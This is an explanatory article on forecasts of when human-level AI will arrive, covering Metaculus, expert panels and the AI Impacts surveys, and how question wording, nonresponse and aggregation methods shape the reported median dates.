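# Metaculus and expert-survey forecasts of human-level AI, and whether their agreement is evidence

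## What are these forecasts, and why does it matter whether the forecasters are independent?

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will match or surpass people at most or all kinds of work. Since the early 2010s, forecasters have included AI researchers answering questionnaires, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus, experts whom research institutes recruit into standing panels, and small teams that build mathematical models of AI progress. "Human-level AI" is an umbrella term for the different targets they have forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a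 review for the research organisation RAND, use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Because doing most tasks is a lower bar than doing every task, a forecast date is hard to interpret without its definition.

The dates come from different people using different methods. Whether closeness between the dates counts as confirmation depends on how the forecasters arrived at their dates and on what a "date" is, which is less simple than it looks.

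### What a forecast of a date contains

A careful forecast of when an event will happen is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the years in which the event might happen and may reserve some for "never". Suppose a forecaster, Vera, thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Her median date is 2045, the year by which she gives even odds. She does not expect the event in 2045 in particular, because she spreads 40% of the probability over the fifteen years before that date and another 40% over the fifty-five years after it, so any single year gets a few percent at most. The last 10% covers everything after 2100, including the possibility that it never happens.

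Tom's three years are 2042, 2045 and 2049. A journalist who reported only median dates would print 2045 for both him and Vera. But a ministry deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI by 2030 would get a one-in-ten chance from Vera and a chance close to zero from Tom. Someone planning pensions for children born today would learn from Vera, but not from Tom, that human-level AI may not arrive during those children's working lives. If it arrived in 2032, Vera could reasonably say that she had allowed for it, while Tom would have been badly wrong.

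A median date can move even when nobody has learned very much. Vera had placed a 10% probability on human-level AI arriving by the end of 2030. If 2030 passes and it hasn't arrived, she has to spread that 10% over the later years. Her median date then moves some years past 2045, although the rest of her thinking stays the same.

Organisers collect these curves in different ways. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents three probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half three time spans and asked for probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. Metaculus users shape a curve on the screen, and the site marks its median and the dates by which it reaches 25% and 75% probability. The organisers then need one date for the whole group, which is also called a median. Metaculus's community prediction is the median of its users' forecasts, with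 more weight given to recent ones. Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' curves and took the year at which the averaged curve reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) observes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and combining the survey data require judgment.

### Four ways of gathering forecasts

The simplest method is to ask AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done this four times since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). For the 2023 round, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her colleagues wrote individually to every author they could reach from six leading AI publication venues. They kept the invitation vague to reduce self-selection by people with strong opinions about AI risk, and offered $50 for taking part, regardless of the answers given. Respondents replied through a private link and did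 not see one another's forecasts. However, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation linked to earlier rounds, so respondents could look up previous results. Grace calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, according to its *Less Noise, More Truth*, and users can revise their forecasts for as long as a question stays open. They earn points for accuracy, mostly for reputation, though some tournaments offer cash prizes. When a question opens, the site hides the community prediction for a while so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones. After that, users can see it unless they choose to hide it, and they can read one another's reasoning in the comments. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says the community prediction is better than most of the individual forecasts that go into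 it. A user with no view of her own can therefore expect to beat the average user by repeating it, which increases the number of forecasters without adding any information.

A recruited panel falls between a survey and a platform. The best-known one is LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025 and which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute invited prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, and 339 of them had completed at least one questionnaire by the time of the paper. Sixty superforecasters also take part, chosen for their excellent scored records in mostly geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Panelists write out their reasons, and the organisers tie their rewards to accuracy, which earlier expert surveys did not do. The same people answer successive waves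 of questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth wave repeated a question from the first. Because the institute publishes results while the panel is still running, panelists can know how the panel answered in earlier waves. Some panelists joined because Murphy and colleagues let invited experts recommend other candidates, which led to 172 more invitations.

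The last method needs only a few people and a model. In the most influential type, according to Sarma and colleagues, modellers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and then project when that much will be available. Other modellers add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. No scoring rule applies to this work. Modellers stand to gain influence, and readers hold them to account because they can see each assumption and dispute it. This is an advantage over surveys, whose respondents may never have written down their reasons. But Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to one biological assumption can shift the resulting date by decades, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to replicate the main models. Colleagues who build a model together share its assumptions, so their agreement with each other is weak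 evidence. They can also read everyone else's published forecasts before they choose their inputs.

### Scores, calibration and an event that has not happened

Metaculus and the LEAP organisers both judge forecasters like Vera with proper scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into points in such a way that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what she really believes. Many sensible-looking rules fail that test, as an example from Metaculus shows. Suppose a forecaster must say how likely a die is to land on six, and earns as many points as the probability she gave to whatever then happens. She knows that the right answer is about 17%. Saying so earns her 0.72 on average, but saying 5% earns her 0.80, so the rule rewards her for understating the chance of a six. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, under which 17% does better on average than either 5% or 30%. This rule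 also penalises confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains almost nothing if the event happens and loses a good deal if it does not. On a question about dates, her points depend on how much probability she placed around the correct date, so Tom would beat Vera comfortably if the answer were 2045 and lose heavily if it were 2032.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. It takes many forecasts to check this. Calibration doesn't measure how much she knows, since someone who says "50%" before every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated but can't predict how the coin will land.

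Both measures need outcomes, and there are none for the arrival of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record at predicting it. Time does test the early part of a curve. A forecaster who in 2015 gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2025 has already done badly. But most of Vera's probability lies decades ahead, and the years so far have hardly tested it. Even the arrival will give each forecaster only one result, and Metaculus warns that a score on one question is not very informative. A forecaster who was wildly overconfident about a year that turned out to be right would score best.

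Organisers look for substitutes. Murphy and colleagues mix questions that resolve within months with questions about the distant future, partly to see whether people who do well on the near ones hold different views about the far ones. This is sensible, but it assumes that skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues point out that a person may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test score by next year, and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They also find no empirical basis for choosing between AI researchers, who know the field but have no special training in forecasting, and superforecasters, who have the training but don't know the field.

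Incentives also weaken over such long periods, because a score that arrives in thirty years gives forecasters little reason to think hard today. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* notes that a betting market also cannot reward a correct forecast of an event that would prevent the payout, and many people believe that human-level AI might lead to human extinction.

### Ten witnesses and ten newspaper readers

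People can't check these forecasts for accuracy, so they rely on agreement among them instead. Sarma and colleagues, for example, argue that a shift in the same direction across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. They also remark that AGI forecasting draws heavily on a narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives. This gives reason to doubt that the methods are independent.

Witness statements about a crash show why independence matters. Suppose ten people at different corners of a junction see the crash, and each tells the police, before talking to anyone else, that the van went through a red light. Only the crash itself connects their statements, so although one of them may have misjudged the light, it would be an odd coincidence for all ten to misjudge it in the same way. If the ten had instead been at home and read about the red light in the same newspaper, the police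 would still have ten matching statements, but one mistake by the reporter would make them all wrong. Interviewing another hundred readers would not help.

The readers may still be right. The reporter may have watched the footage from a traffic camera, and so know more about the light than most people who were there. The readers' agreement counts for as much as the report does, which may be a lot. Witnesses can also share an error without ever speaking to each other. If low sun made an amber light look red from every corner of the junction, ten honest witnesses would all wrongly say it was red.

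Forecasters may agree about human-level AI for three reasons. They may have separate evidence, as when an engineer who has watched AI systems fail at practical work and an economist who has studied how firms replace labour independently arrive at similar dates. Each additional forecaster is then a reason for more confidence. They may all rely on the same good evidence, such as one sound set of measurements of AI progress. The date then deserves trust, but a hundred forecasters justify little more confidence than one who has read the measurements carefully. Or they may share a mistake, in which case the number of forecasters makes the error look better supported than it is. Real cases can combine these reasons.

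Forecasters who answer privately can still be influenced by the same information. LEAP's organisers give every panelist historical figures as background. For a question about what share of US working hours would involve AI assistance, they gave a current level of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. Murphy and colleagues later used a baseline of 4.1%, after the paper's estimates were revised. Whatever effect the low figure had on the forecasts, every panelist saw it. ESPAI's respondents could also have based their expectations on the same papers and conversations, because although they did not see each other's answers, they had all published at the same few venues.

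A median does not show why forecasters agree. Ten forecasts clustered around 2045 have a median of about 2045 whether the forecasters investigated separately, read one good report or read one bad one. The tightness of the cluster is not much better as a guide, and even a loose cluster does not prove independence, since people can scatter widely around a wrong centre. Adding respondents makes the median steadier because individual errors tend to cancel, but it does not reduce an error that everyone shares. Metaculus makes the same reservation when it explains why crowds forecast well, saying that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". Checking that condition requires knowing what the forecasters had read, whom they had listened to, and how they did as a group on questions that have since come due.

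## What have surveys of AI researchers predicted?

AI researchers have been answering surveys about the future of their field since at least 2009, judging by the earlier work that Grace and colleagues list. In the main surveys since 2012, the median date for machines that can do most or all human work as well as people has ranged from 2040 to 2076, excluding one differently worded question that produces dates in the next century. The earliest date comes from the oldest of these surveys, which also used the least demanding definition, so the differences between surveys don't simply reflect researchers growing more or less hopeful.

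### The surveys of 2012 to 2019

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked for the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime. Across the four groups, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*).

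This is a fairly modest standard. A machine that matched the average accountant, teacher and driver could meet it even if it was expensive, the best people in those professions still did better, and it could not do some other jobs at all.

Katja Grace and her colleagues kept the name when they ran the first ESPAI in 2016, but made the definition stricter, requiring AI to do every task rather than most professions. They excluded only aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. The shared name has caused confusion, and in a 2026 review of the field, Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's definition to Grace's results. A reader who relied on that review would read the date for "every task" as the date for "most professions", and would think that researchers expect AI to manage most professions later than they do.

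Grace also chose respondents differently. Her team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061. For "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2136. The wording of the questions may explain part of this 75-year gap between two very similar targets.

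In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences the year before. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, about one in five. Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. This group's combined forecast had been 2062 in 2016, close to that of the full sample, and was 2076 in 2019. The expected wait grew from 46 years to 57, so the forecast moved back by much more than the three years that had passed. This is the only result here that follows the same people over time. However, the group had at most 352 members, and one small group's change of mind is weak evidence about the field.

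### The rounds of 2022 and 2023

The second round of ESPAI ran from June to August 2022. Grace and colleagues invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 replied. The response rate was about 17% after several reminders, according to AI Impacts. The HLMI date had barely changed since 2016, moving one year earlier to 2060, but the FAOL date had moved 28 years later, to 2164. The team first reported an HLMI date of 2059, which became 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

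For the third round, in October 2023, the team added three more conferences and a journal. It collected about 21,800 names and 18,459 working email addresses. The team settled on the $50 reward after a trial in which a small paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than a small unpaid one. The survey had 2,778 participants, or 15% of those with working addresses.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person only some of the questions. For HLMI, 1,714 people answered, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, 774 people answered, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The team also asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field, with 91 answers, followed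 by life, physical and social science with 77.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward to get a date. Someone who had worked in an area for ten years and thought it had come a quarter of the way would get a date thirty years off. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL when the team asked directly. The projection only weakly supports the HLMI answer, because it covers one area of AI rather than every task. It also assumes a steady pace, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The median respondent had worked there for only five years, which is a short period to base a 19-year projection on.

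Individual forecasts varied widely in 2023, as they had in 2022. The statistical margin around the combined forecast narrowed, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to a larger number of respondents, not to closer agreement among them. When 671 respondents were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 46% said "a moderate amount" and another 10% said "a lot". A median date such as 2047 is therefore the middle of a wide range of opinions and may be the forecast of only a few researchers.

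### Why the date fell by thirteen years

The HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, fourteen months later. Chance is very unlikely to explain the change. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 10,000 times. The 48-year fall in the FAOL date would occur about once in 200.

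The four added venues were a more serious possible explanation. If their authors had always expected HLMI sooner, inviting them would have made the forecast date earlier without anyone changing their mind. The team checked this by looking at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the 2022 round. In the comparisons the team made, these respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider invitation list does not explain the fall.

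The comparison covers the same venues, but the people who published in them in 2022 were partly different from those who published in 2021. Newcomers to a fast-growing field might have joined it because they expected a lot from it. To rule this out, the team would have had to ask the same people twice, as Zhang did. Still, it is hard to see how one year's turnover could shift the date so far when the previous six years' turnover had not.

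The events of the year are therefore the most likely cause of the shift. Between the two rounds, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic released rival systems. Two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. Grace and colleagues describe these events as background and do not measure their effect. If the events did cause the shift, thousands of researchers changed their forecasts in the same direction after watching the same few products. They may have been right to do so, but the shift would then rest on far fewer pieces of evidence than there were respondents.

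The shift can also be measured in probability. The 2022 combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those two points gives about 33% by 2047, the date by which the next survey's forecast reached 50%. On this rough estimate, the researchers' probability of HLMI by 2047 rose by 17 percentage points, or by less if the 2022 curve climbed faster at first and then levelled off. That is a substantial change, though less dramatic than the thirteen-year shift in the 50% date suggests. The 10% date moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

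Expectations for particular tasks also changed little. The team asked about 32 identical tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date for HLMI, the ability to do every task, moved thirteen years earlier. Part of this difference could be explained if researchers simply came to think that AI was progressing faster, because a general speed-up takes more years off a long wait than off a short one. The wait for HLMI fell from about 38 years to 24. The same proportional cut would turn an eight-year wait in 2022 into a five-year wait in 2023, moving that task's date from 2030 to 2028. This would still be twice the average shift, so researchers seem to have revised their view of the distant goal more than their view of the steps towards it.

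### The 2024 round

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and posted the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The title also describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The paper describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues, and there were about 1,200 fewer of them than in 2023. AI Impacts says elsewhere that tens of thousands of people received invitations to the 2024 survey but did not take part, which implies a response rate below the previous round's 15%.

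Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent in this round did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the month the paper came out. The 2023 round's forecast for this milestone was 27 years, or about 2050, so the researchers do not seem to have moved their date any earlier. The apparent four-year delay may mean nothing, since Todd gives a median answer and the 2023 figure comes from averaged curves.

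### Who answers, and who doesn't

The survey had 2,778 respondents, but more than 15,000 other people were invited and did not reply. This nonresponse matters more than the size of the sample. Because Grace's team averages its respondents' curves, it is easy to calculate how much the missing researchers could change the result. If they would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the respondents' 50%, the figure for everyone invited would be about 42%, and the date for even odds would be several years after 2047.

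A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. AI Impacts adds that a similar survey of AI researchers, published by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, was 50% larger but had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that the organisers did their job well, but not that the 85% who didn't reply think like those who did. Even with a typical response rate, the bias can be large if the survey's subject affects who replies.

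For the 2023 round, the team gathered what information it could about people who had not replied, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The exception that most affects the dates is people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia. AI Impacts reports that they were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and that those who did respond expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. The survey therefore leans slightly towards later dates. If half of those invited had studied in Asia, they would make up 42% of the respondents, and restoring the missing eight percentage points would make the average date a little under a year earlier. This is small beside the thirteen-year shift between rounds. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. Nobody has established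 why researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences differ so much by where they took their first degree.

Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes from AI, whether good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the totals much. Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Respondents from the old and new venues also held similar opinions, although two of the added conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, cover a wider range of AI topics than NeurIPS and ICML do. But everyone invited had recently published at a leading academic venue, which excluded engineers who build frontier systems at AI companies and publish nothing.

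### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Critics of the surveys have objected that people who fear AI are more willing to answer questions about it. Most of them are referring to the finding that the median respondent gives at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The objection could also apply to the predicted dates, since someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to worry about it than someone who expects it in two hundred years.

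Katja Grace replied in the methodology FAQ of October 2025. She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and mentions that a handful of people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But she argues that there are too few safety researchers to matter. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and safety researchers can be only part of that group.

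She also argues that most people could not have known what they were accepting or declining, because the 2023 invitation vaguely described the subject as "the future of AI progress". Some might have recognised the organisers' names, but when Grace varied the affiliations and logos on the 2022 invitations, the response rate did not change systematically, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Not many people left once they saw the questions, either. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could see only the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, about 95% reached the end. If many researchers who think the risks far-fetched had been staying away, one would expect more of them to quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

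Her best evidence is AI Impacts' analysis of respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of such machines, which meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole group. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey because of it, so this group's median can't come from people who responded because they were worried.

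This settles the question about risk reasonably well, but not the question about dates, because the figure that stayed the same was a probability of disaster. Two groups could agree on that probability and still disagree by twenty years about when HLMI will arrive. The proper test would be to make the same comparison using HLMI dates.

Optimism could distort the dates as well as worry. Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This would bias the dates in the same direction as over-representing worried researchers, because both groups tend to think that powerful AI is coming, while a researcher who finds the whole idea silly may delete the email. However, some of AI's strongest critics also decline to take part. In 2024 the organisers let people who declined say why. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent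 consequences they expected from this kind of research. One of the concerns they raised was that long-term risks draw attention away from present problems. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of people invited are too few to support a conclusion.

The argument that worried researchers are a small minority may also be out of date. In 2023 about 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two questions differ, and neither is about when human-level AI will arrive. But if concern is now this common, a survey with many worried respondents may reflect the field.

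Based on the evidence about region, the date from the 2023 survey should be about a year earlier. Self-selection by people with strong expectations would make the date too early, but nobody has measured by how much. Neither correction would make the answers to the different questions agree.

| Survey | Asked | Respondents (response rate) | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Four groups | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
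| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 352 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| | | | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 (20%) | Human-level AI, recontacted 2016 respondents only | 2076 (2062 when first asked) |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 (about 17%) | HLMI | 2060 |
| | | | FAOL | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 |
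| | | | FAOL | 2116 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | Solving a long-standing mathematical problem | About 2054 |

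## How much of a survey's answer comes from the wording and the arithmetic?

In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 (HLMI) and every job by 2116 (FAOL). Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the 69-year gap almost certainly comes from the questions rather than from differences between the groups. Wording and processing also affect each date individually, sometimes by more than the 13 years that the HLMI forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

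### Four versions of one question

Grace and colleagues designed ESPAI partly to test how its wording affected the answers. They randomly assigned respondents to the question about tasks or the one about occupations. They also randomly assigned each person one format for all the timing questions. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50.

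Adamczewski tabulated the raw 2023 answers. The last column below leaves out the lowest and the highest 15% of answers.

| Target | What respondents estimated | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 2 to 20 |
| | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| | Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| | Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
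| | Chance within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| | Chance within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |
| FAOL | Years until a 10% chance | 40 | 10 to 100 |
| | Years until a 50% chance | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| | Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 35 to 500 |
| | Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| | Chance within 20 years | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| | Chance within 50 years | 10% | 0% to 60% |

Among researchers who gave years, the median was 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was a 30% chance at 20 years and a 50% chance at 40 years. The first group's median for a 10% chance was five years, and the second group's was ten.

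The FAOL answers conflict less than they appear to, since someone could consistently give a 10% chance after 50 years and a 50% chance after 70. But the respondents who gave years put the 10% chance at 40 years and the 50% chance at 70. A straight line between those points passes through about 23% at 50 years, more than twice the 10% that the other group gave.

Grace and colleagues built a separate combined forecast from each half of the HLMI respondents. The forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) for the half that gave years, and after 34 years (2057) for the half that gave probabilities for fixed years. The published date of 2047 is a compromise that depends on the team's decision to split the sample equally. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at ten to fifteen years, slightly less than the gap here. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and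 2022 surveys, and in questions about ordinary jobs. Respondents who estimated the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%, but about 85% of those who named the year when the chance would reach 50% chose 2043 or earlier.

The survey does not show why this happens, but asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will. A respondent who doubts this has to write "never" in a box meant for a number, while one who is given fixed years can enter a low percentage. Offering a 40-year period may also make a 40-year wait seem reasonable.

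Some respondents also misunderstood the fixed-years question. The chance that something will happen within 20 years can't be lower than the chance that it will happen within ten, yet Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers in which the probabilities fell over time, out of about 17,800 answers to all the timing questions. They discarded another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100% and the respondent had given falling probabilities to another question. These people had probably divided 100% among the periods. Someone who meant 20% for the first decade, 30% for the second and 50% for later would have entered 20, 30 and 50. Unless that person gave falling probabilities elsewhere, the team would have kept the answer and read it as a 30% chance within 20 years, when the respondent meant 50%. This mistake makes forecasts look later, as in the observed gap, but it is unclear how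 many people made it without being caught.

Careful drafting does not remove the effects of wording. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who talked through their reasoning as they answered, but Katja Grace still lists inconsistency between wordings among the survey's main weaknesses. Her team's paper mentions a far more extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. College graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI, and those who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave answers nearly a million times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway.

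### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In the 2016 survey, researchers put FAOL about 75 years after HLMI. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. But jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. If anything, FAOL should come first, because a task that belongs to no job could delay HLMI but not FAOL.

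Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so someone answering about FAOL could have allowed for a war or a collapse that halted research. In the raw answers, respondents who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at about 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL, on average. For disruption alone to explain that difference, they would have to see about a 65% chance of a disaster within 20 years bad enough to prevent full automation. Few people are likely to believe that, so the missing assumption can explain only a small part of the gap.

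The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and forecast when that would happen. Someone who has just predicted that a job won't be automated until 2100 can't consistently predict that all jobs will be automated by 2050. The HLMI respondents did not have to identify the hardest task before they answered.

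Respondents may also have misread FAOL as a question about what society will allow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that the gap would make sense if researchers expected people to keep AI out of at least one job. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which should have prevented this reading. But Sarma and colleagues had time to study the wording and still describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some of the researchers who answered the whole survey in about 15 minutes probably made the same mistake. The mistake is easier to make with "full automation of labor", which sounds like an economic event, than with "machine intelligence".

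Researchers may also see a job as more than a bundle of tasks. A surgeon takes responsibility for a patient, deals with whatever goes wrong and works with a team, and someone who lists a surgeon's tasks may leave all of this out. If so, the respondents who answered about occupations were thinking of something harder than a set of tasks, even though the definitions don't support the distinction.

Mowshowitz concludes that readers should take 2047 as the researchers' opinion and use 2116 only for comparison with other answers to the same wording, because researchers probably think more clearly about the HLMI question. The rest of the survey gives some reason to doubt that they do. Machines that can do every task can solve long-standing mathematical problems, perform a surgeon's work and carry out AI research, yet the 2023 forecasts put HLMI earlier than all three. Respondents asked about "every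 task" seem to have pictured a generally very capable machine without checking whether it could do the tasks their colleagues considered hardest. The survey had at least made the FAOL respondents think about hard cases. Dwelling on the most stubborn job may have made them too pessimistic about it, so 2116 isn't necessarily the better forecast, but that possibility is a poor reason to discard it.

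People who cite the survey have mostly ignored the later date. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that 2047 became known as the researchers' forecast partly because citing authors chose it over another date from the same survey.

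### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three points, and the organisers needed a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. In its cumulative form, this is a smooth curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, which is enough to pass through two points exactly but usually not through three. For each respondent the team chose the curve with the smallest total squared error:

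(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Here each p is a probability from the respondent's answers and each q is the curve's value at the same date.

Adamczewski objects that this formula counts a miss of ten percentage points the same wherever it occurs. Moving a forecast from 50% to 60% is a moderate change, but moving it from 90% to almost 100% removes nearly all the doubt the respondent expressed. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way.

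Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. Many individual forecasts changed, but the combined forecast hardly did. Changing the formula for measuring the error also made little difference. The choice of curve therefore matters for studying individual respondents, but it does not explain the headline dates.

This reassurance is weaker for FAOL, because the fitted curves also supply probabilities for years that nobody was asked about. The HLMI date of 2047 is 24 years after the survey, within the 40 years that the fixed-years question covered, but the FAOL date of 2116 is 93 years after it. Respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL went no further than 50 years, or 2073, when their median answer was 10%. For that half of the sample, the probabilities for 2116 are entirely extrapolated. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches a 100% chance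 of full automation, even when it is fitted to the answers of a researcher who thinks some job may always be beyond machines.

### Combining people who disagree

Grace and colleagues then combined hundreds of curves into one by taking, for each year, the mean of the probabilities on everyone's curves. A person who answered "never" therefore contributed close to zero. Averaging the respondents' dates does not work, because a few extreme answers can dominate the result. Among those who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean wait was about 784,000 years. The survey data recorded "never" as 100 million years, and three such answers among the nearly 400 people in this group would be enough to produce that figure.

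Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Karl, disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Ines gives it a 40% chance within ten years and is nearly certain it will arrive within forty. Karl gives it no chance within twenty years and a 30% chance within eighty.

| Years from now | Ines | Karl | Mean of Ines and Karl | Mona | Mean of all three | Median of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
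| 20 | 80% | 0% | 40% | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| 40 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 70% | 57% | 70% |
| 80 | 100% | 30% | 65% | 95% | 75% | 95% |

The mean of Ines's and Karl's curves reaches 50% after forty years, although Ines's curve reaches 50% in under twenty years and Karl's takes more than eighty. At forty years, Ines is almost certain the event will have happened, while Karl still thinks it very unlikely.

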